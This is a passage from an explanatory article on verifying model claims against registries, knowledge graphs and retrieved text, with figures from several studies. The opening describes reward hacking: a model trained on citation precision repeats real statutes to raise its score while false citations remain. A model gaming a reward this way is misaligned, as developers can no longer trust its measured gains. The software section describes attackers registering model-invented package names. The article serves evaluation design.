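With the signal always on, the model learned to repeat citations of real statutes, which raised the reward sharply but hardly improved its ability to apply the right ones. An answer with one real and one false citation scores 1/2 = 0.50. If the model cites the real statute four more times, the score rises to 5/6 = 0.83, although the false citation is still there.

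Based on the averages, repetition could explain most of the rise in reward to 0.934, with a drop in false citations explaining the rest. The original answers contained about 1.5 false citations each (3.18 × 0.458). If that number had stayed the same while the total number of citations per answer rose to 12.46, the reward would have reached about 0.88.

A reward based on the share of citations that are real can also favour answers that say less. An answer with ten citations, eight of them real, scores 0.8, while an answer with only two citations, both real, scores 1.0 even if it leaves out most of the relevant law. Hu and colleagues' model did not learn to say less, probably because the main reward penalised missing statutes.

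Counting each statute once would stop the repetition, but the program must also measure what is missing. Suppose the case requires eight statutes, and the longer answer cites all of them plus two false ones. Its precision is 0.8 and its recall is 1.0, which gives an F1-score of 0.89. The two-citation answer has a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1-score is 0.40. The program can calculate recall and the F1-score only if someone has listed the statutes that each case requires.

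A model rewarded only for covering the required points can add any amount of unnecessary or false material without lowering its reward. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a reward that corrects this by combining coverage with the share of the answer that is both necessary and true.

An answer may contain many true claims without answering the question. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the share of its claims that web searches supported. The share rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a judge model judged the new answers better than the original model's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of supported claims raised the share to 74.5% but lowered that figure to 36.9%.

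In an early experiment, the model answered a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes with one sentence about him and many correct facts about immigration law. When the researchers instead combined the first reward with one for relevance and general quality, 68.1% of the claims had support and the preference rate rose to 54.4%.

### Keeping one check out of training

A check becomes less useful as a test once a developer uses it as a reward, because training also reinforces the errors the check misses. In the invented example below, a model writes 1,000 citations before such training and 1,000 after it, and the check wrongly flags 2% of the real citations.

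| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| False citations | 100 | 60 |
| False citations that the check misses | 10 | 30 |
| All citations flagged | 108 | 49 |

The model has improved, but by less than the drop in flags suggests, and three times as many false citations now pass the check. Although the statute database is still as independent of the model as before, the model's output now depends on the check, so passing it is weaker evidence that a citation is correct.

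A held-out check, whose results never influence training, can show whether an improvement extends beyond the check used to reward the model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the number of citations per answer served this purpose and revealed the repetition. A developer could also have lawyers judge whether the cited statutes support the argument in a sample of answers.

Testing a model on new cases won't expose a faulty check if the same check scores both the training and test cases. *Lung-R1* describes keeping the evaluation cases out of the reward, which shows whether the model can handle unfamiliar patients. Kansal and Jha kept the paths in their training and test questions separate, but drew both sets from the same graph. If the graph wrongly listed a drug as unsuitable for a disease, as Du and colleagues found in PrimeKG, the model could learn the error from the reward and be marked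 correct for repeating it in the test.

Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by using different models to check claims and judge answers in the final evaluation. The separation was partial because both claim checkers used the same general method and searched Google for evidence. For a medical model, a stronger test would use a graph from another source and have clinicians review a sample, including claims that neither graph covers.

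A held-out check can also become less reliable if a developer repeatedly uses it to choose between versions of a model, because the developer will partly be selecting for versions that happen to suit the check. Hu and colleagues kept a third set of cases for the final test because their method may consult the development cases up to 55 times to decide when to drop signals and which version to restore.

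## Whether the checks work outside narrow fields

Medical codes and court citations suit these checks unusually well. A check is likely to work in another field if that field meets four conditions.

- *An accepted authority.* Someone decides what belongs on the list, and people in the field accept the decision. The MSSO does this for MedDRA, but nobody keeps an official list of the causes of the First World War.
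- *Stable identifiers.* Each entry has a code or name that refers to one thing, and the maintainers record any change in its meaning.
- *Errors in terms or simple relations.* A lookup can expose a wrong drug code. It cannot expose a weak argument built from correct facts.
- *Money for upkeep.* Companies' fees, for example, help to pay for the MSSO's work on MedDRA.

### Software packages

Programmers install ready-made code, called packages, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can then register the invented name and publish malicious code under it. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) includes a test in which a user asked for help with a nonexistent npm package, and 16 of 17 models went along with the request. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example and a security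 tip.

A registry lookup immediately exposes software packages that a model has invented. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and later checked the packages they named against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the mentions were of packages that did not exist when the model answered.

Earlier versions of the study used fixed lists of package names from 2025. The recheck shows how often that simpler method was wrong. The table covers the 1,394 mentions by Claude Haiku 4.5 that the old method had flagged.

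| Result of the recheck | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Invented package | 1,098 |
| Import name of a real package | 189 |
| Package already existed when the model answered | 51 |
| Name that no registry would accept | 44 |
| Undecided | 11 |
| Spelling variant of a real package | 1 |

A Python package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. For example, programmers install PyYAML but write "import yaml". Synonyms like these and an outdated list caused at least 241 false alarms (17% of the flags), as they did in medicine. But the model had mentioned packages about 30,000 times, so the old method wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of its correct mentions.

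Registries have clear identifiers, and they are simple to maintain because programmers add their own packages. But neither registry reviews first-time uploads, so finding a name there shows only that someone registered it. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, at least one of them with malware, and a lookup would now find those names. If a developer used registry lookups as a training reward, an attacker could register invented names so that the training rewarded them.

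A field can also have good identifiers without a good way to detect false statements. For example, software can confirm that a term exists in the materials science ontology that Vaidya and colleagues tested, but it can refute very little of what a model writes about that term.

### Checking general claims against Wikidata

Wikidata, a general knowledge graph that anyone can edit, has 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements, according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025). Its contents differ from what models tend to write. Scholarly articles make up 38% of its entities. When researchers had GPT-4.1 write out its knowledge as triplets, the most common relations included "notable work" and "notable for", which are much less prominent in Wikidata.

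In *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2025) checked 76 facts that GPT-4.1 had written about William Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War. Software linked the terms in each fact to Wikidata and looked there for the stated relation.

| Result | Facts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 36 | 47.4% |
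| Apparently contradicted | 26 | 34.2% |
| Not found | 13 | 17.1% |
| Relation not supported by the software | 1 | 1.3% |

Of the 26 apparent contradictions, 24 were linking errors, so at most two were real. For example, the software linked "Hamlet" to the 1948 film and so rejected Shakespeare as its author. With perfect linking, the software could have confirmed or rejected 62 of the 76 facts (82%).

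The results varied widely by relation. The software verified 20 of 21 birth and death years but none of nine claims about who influenced whom, because Wikidata records few such relations. The test was also easier than checking a full answer, because the subjects were famous and the researchers had selected relations that a database can check.

Knowledge bases have lower coverage of obscure subjects. *GPTKB v1.5* (2025) reports that only 43% of the subjects in a graph made from GPT-4.1's knowledge were in Wikidata. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) reports 63% for a later graph of the same kind. Both figures count each subject or entity once, so they understate coverage of the famous subjects that people ask about most.

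Relations are again harder to cover than terms. *Validating ChatGPT Facts through RDF Knowledge Graphs and Sentence Similarity* (2023) tested facts about Greek people, places and events against DBpedia, a graph derived from Wikipedia. DBpedia contained 80% to 90% of the entity identifiers that ChatGPT wrote, depending on the subject. It contained 77% of the relation identifiers for people, 66% for places and 35% for events.

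Wikidata's entries can be wrong too. In an audit of obscure facts, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) found that about 95% of founding years passed a check against the web, compared with 75% of founders, 50% of screenwriters and 25% of company headquarters, which were often out of date. These percentages are rough because the audit used only about 120 web checks, but accuracy seems to vary enough that a developer should decide separately for each relation whether to trust Wikidata.

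*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models, and Search-Based Retrieval* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results on 1,000 short claims from the FEVER benchmark. GPT-4o mini judged each claim using different evidence.

| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the model's memory) | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
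| Web search | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then web search if needed | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

The DBpedia graph made the verdicts more precise, but its F1-score was only slightly higher than the score from the model's memory. Adding the graph to web search raised F1 by less than 0.01. The task also favoured DBpedia, because people had written the FEVER claims from Wikipedia and the researchers had removed claims for which Wikipedia lacked enough information. When they included those claims, accuracy was 70%.

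No study has directly measured what share of the claims in complete, open-ended answers Wikidata can check. The 82% figure is probably close to the upper limit, since it depends on perfect linking, famous subjects and suitable relations. For obscure subjects, the share could easily be below half.

### Joining many vocabularies

Combining existing sources is one way to cover more. *MEDAKA* (Sengupta, Selby and colleagues, 2025) describes two biomedical examples. PrimeKG joins 20 sources, and SPOKE joins 41 databases into a graph with 27 million nodes.

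Joining vocabularies adds terms more readily than it adds useful relations between terms. The UMLS, the largest joined collection in medicine described so far, still lacked most of the relations that Alber and colleagues needed.

Someone also has to decide when terms in two sources mean the same thing, which is hard even within one graph. For sculptures, Wikidata's "creator" is often the foundry that cast the bronze instead of the sculptor. Its "screenwriter" sometimes includes people who wrote only the story. If a developer joins Wikidata to a database that lists only the screenplay's writers, a checker may find two different answers for the same film.

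The developer can reduce such conflicts by recording where each statement came from and choosing one authoritative source for each relation. The result is a collection of narrow checks, with software that picks the right one for each claim. This design is sensible, but it extends checking only to fields that already have a good list.

### Building graphs with language models

A language model can build a knowledge graph where none exists. Sengupta and colleagues made one, MEDAKA, from about 13,000 drug leaflets on the website of Ireland's medicines regulator. Llama 3.3 70B read each leaflet five times and extracted triplets for nine relations, including side effects, ingredients and storage instructions. The researchers kept the 466,359 triplets that appeared in at least three of the five readings.

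In a manual check of 3,549 triplets from 100 leaflets, 96.6% were correct, 2.5% partly correct and 0.9% wrong. At that rate, the whole graph has about 4,500 wrong triplets. To measure recall, the researchers compared ten leaflets with the graph and found that 79 of 619 relations were missing, a recall of 87.2%. A checker that treated every missing entry as false would therefore flag about one in eight true statements from the leaflets. It would also need a way to match different wordings of the same term, because the researchers standardised terms only by converting them to lower case.

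Research papers are harder to convert into graphs than leaflets with a standard layout. In *GraphMERT*, Belova, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built graphs from papers about diabetes, using a small model of the same name. The model has 80 million parameters and learns from the papers and a starter graph. The researchers compared it with Qwen3-32B, a general language model 400 times its size.

| Measure | GraphMERT | Qwen3-32B |
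|---|---|---|
| Factual triplets (FActScore) | 69.8% | 40.2% |
| Factual triplets after cleaning | 76.9% | 55.6% |
| Triplets that use relations properly (ValidityScore) | 68.7% | 43.0% |

GraphMERT was clearly better, but about three in ten of its triplets still failed the factual test before cleaning. FActScore measures precision, so these figures don't measure how many facts the program missed. Belova and colleagues advise against using graphs generated by language models in high-stakes fields such as medicine and law.

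Low cost is the main attraction. GPTKB v1.5 has 100 million triplets and cost $14,136 in GPT-4.1 fees. In an evaluation, 75.5% of a sample was judged true and 19.5% false.

A graph built by a language model is a less independent check on model outputs. GPTKB v1.5 is the extreme case because its facts come from GPT-4.1's memory. If GPT-4.1 has learned a false claim that a drug treats a disease, the error can appear in both the graph and the model's answer, and the check will miss it. MEDAKA is more independent because its facts come from leaflets that a regulator has reviewed. But if the model that builds the graph misreads a leaflet, another model answering a question may make the same mistake.

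A graph built with a different company's model may still contain the same errors as the model being checked. In Churilov's experiment, all five models, from four companies, invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented names. A graph built by one of these models could therefore confirm many of the others' most frequent mistakes. GraphMERT links each triplet to the sentence it came from, which lets a reviewer find such errors, but only by reading the sentence.

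### Checking claims against retrieved text

Software can also check a claim without the graph by retrieving passages of text and having a language model, the verifier, judge whether they support it. This method can check far more claims. On biographies, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that Wikipedia articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web searches supported. Nearly all the claims that Wikipedia supported also had support on the web.

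Reference texts have gaps too. In *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini write an encyclopedia of about a million articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and following the links in each article. They then checked a sample of claims against Wikipedia.

| Articles sampled | Subjects in Wikipedia | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
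| One link from Bush | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| Six links from Bush | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |
| Random | 56.7% | 68.4% | 1.2% | 30.5% |

The claim percentages seem to cover only subjects that have a Wikipedia article, since otherwise at least 43% of the claims in the random sample would be unverifiable. If so, and if articles contain similar numbers of claims, Wikipedia could be used to confirm or refute about 40% of all claims in the encyclopedia. The unverifiable claims may be obscure facts or plausible fabrications, so the low rate of refuted claims doesn't show that the model rarely makes things up.

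Retrieving more text helps to a point. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, estimated that 20 web documents about a subject contained 55% of the information in 50 documents and 41% of that in 200. An unsupported claim can therefore become supported when the software reads more pages. The software may also overlook evidence it has already retrieved. In *FactNet* (2026), different wording explained 46% of the examined cases in which a program had failed to match a Wikidata statement to its Wikipedia page.

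### Six verifiers and the errors that clinicians found

In *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether checking claims against retrieved passages catches real mistakes. Clinicians had marked errors in language models' answers to questions about mental health and pregnancy. The main test used 225 sentences, 86 of which contained an error that clinicians had double-checked. For each claim, software retrieved ten passages from a collection of 30.3 million taken from medical papers and textbooks. The verifier then labelled the claim "supported", "refuted", "no evidence" or "ambiguous".

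In the table, only "refuted" counts as a flag. The last column shows the share of the verifier's written explanations in which Claude Opus 4.7 found no fault.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Sound explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 | 54.5% | 34.9% | 42.6% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.4% | 25.6% | 35.2% | 89% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.3% | 22.1% | 32.8% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 58.6% | 19.8% | 29.6% | 75% |
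| MedGemma 27B | 56.0% | 16.3% | 25.2% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 53.8% | 8.1% | 14.1% | 67% |

The verifier with the highest recall found only 30 of the 86 errors, and its explanations were the least sound. GPT-5.4 found 22. Its recall rose to 55.8% when the researchers also counted "no evidence" and "ambiguous" as flags, but more than half of its flags were then wrong. It still missed the other 38 errors because it judged every claim in those sentences to be supported, so sending unresolved claims to a person would not have caught them.

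On the full dataset, where 2% of sentences contained an error, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 17.0% and an F1-score of 8.4%, which implies that only about one in 18 of its flags was correct.

Many of the problems began with retrieval. Only 14.5% of the best retriever's passages were good in every respect the researchers assessed. More than half were too broad or too narrow for the claim. For example, a claim may give an adult dose of ibuprofen in milligrams, while the passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight.

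The verifiers also made mistakes of their own:

- *Reading too much into the evidence*, for example by treating a passage that does not contradict a claim as refuting it. This affected 6.4% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 22.1% of Gemma 3's.
- *Ignoring relevant passages*, in 3.2% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 20.6% of Mistral Small 3's.
- *Misreading medical language*, in 1.4% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 16.0% of Mistral Small 3's.
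- *Claiming more certainty than the evidence allows*, in 2.8% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 15.3% of Gemma 3's.

These rates are approximate, because Claude's labels matched those of human reviewers only 80% of the time.

Giving GPT-5.4 more time to reason did not improve its recall, and replacing the medical collection with web search lowered recall to between 15% and 17%. One reason may be that reputable websites blur distinctions that clinicians consider important. For example, a model wrote that dizziness on standing is "also known as orthostatic hypotension". A clinician marked this as wrong because orthostatic hypotension is a specific diagnosis, but a verifier can easily find pages that mention the two together.

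Verifiers can also disagree, a problem that registry lookups do not have. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) compared two verifiers on 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a tool that answers questions using Reddit posts. MiniCheck, a model built for checking claims, found 28.8% of them unsupported, while a general language model found 11.0% unsupported. Both models found only 8.7% of the claims unsupported.

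### Will the checks stay in narrow fields?

One argument that the checks will stay confined to narrow fields is that lists exist only where someone has a reason to maintain them. Hospitals need billing codes and programmers need package names, but nobody needs an official record of who influenced Karl Marx. Outside such fields, software has to rely on incomplete graphs or a model's reading of text, and it loses much of the benefit of a vocabulary, which is a repeatable answer from an independent source. Huang and colleagues' results support this view most strongly because their test used mistakes that models had actually made and clinicians had identified.

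Many of the failures look fixable, which supports using the checks more widely. Linking errors caused 24 of the 26 apparent contradictions in the Wikidata test, and a model given the whole sentence should link the title to Shakespeare's play rather than the film. With web search, Kolli and colleagues' checker reached an F1-score of 0.909 without any special training. Checking is also cheap. Huang and colleagues paid $149.82 to have GPT-5.4 judge 27,751 claims, or about half a cent each.

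Huang and colleagues conclude that the failures are fundamental to checking claims against retrieved text, but their results leave some doubt about this. The stronger general models gave sounder explanations for their verdicts, and OpenAI has since released models stronger than GPT-5.4. However, sounder explanations did not reliably lead to higher recall in their test.

The evidence that the checks work more widely is strongest for finding support for true statements, where more text and better linking clearly help. The evidence that they catch false statements is much weaker. Kolli and colleagues got good results, but on short claims that people wrote to be checkable, so those results are a poor guide to how well the method would catch a subtle mistake in a long answer. For now, the results support using lookups in any field with a well-kept register, including software, and human review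 for the rest of an open-ended answer. Repeating Huang and colleagues' test with current models would show whether that division still holds.
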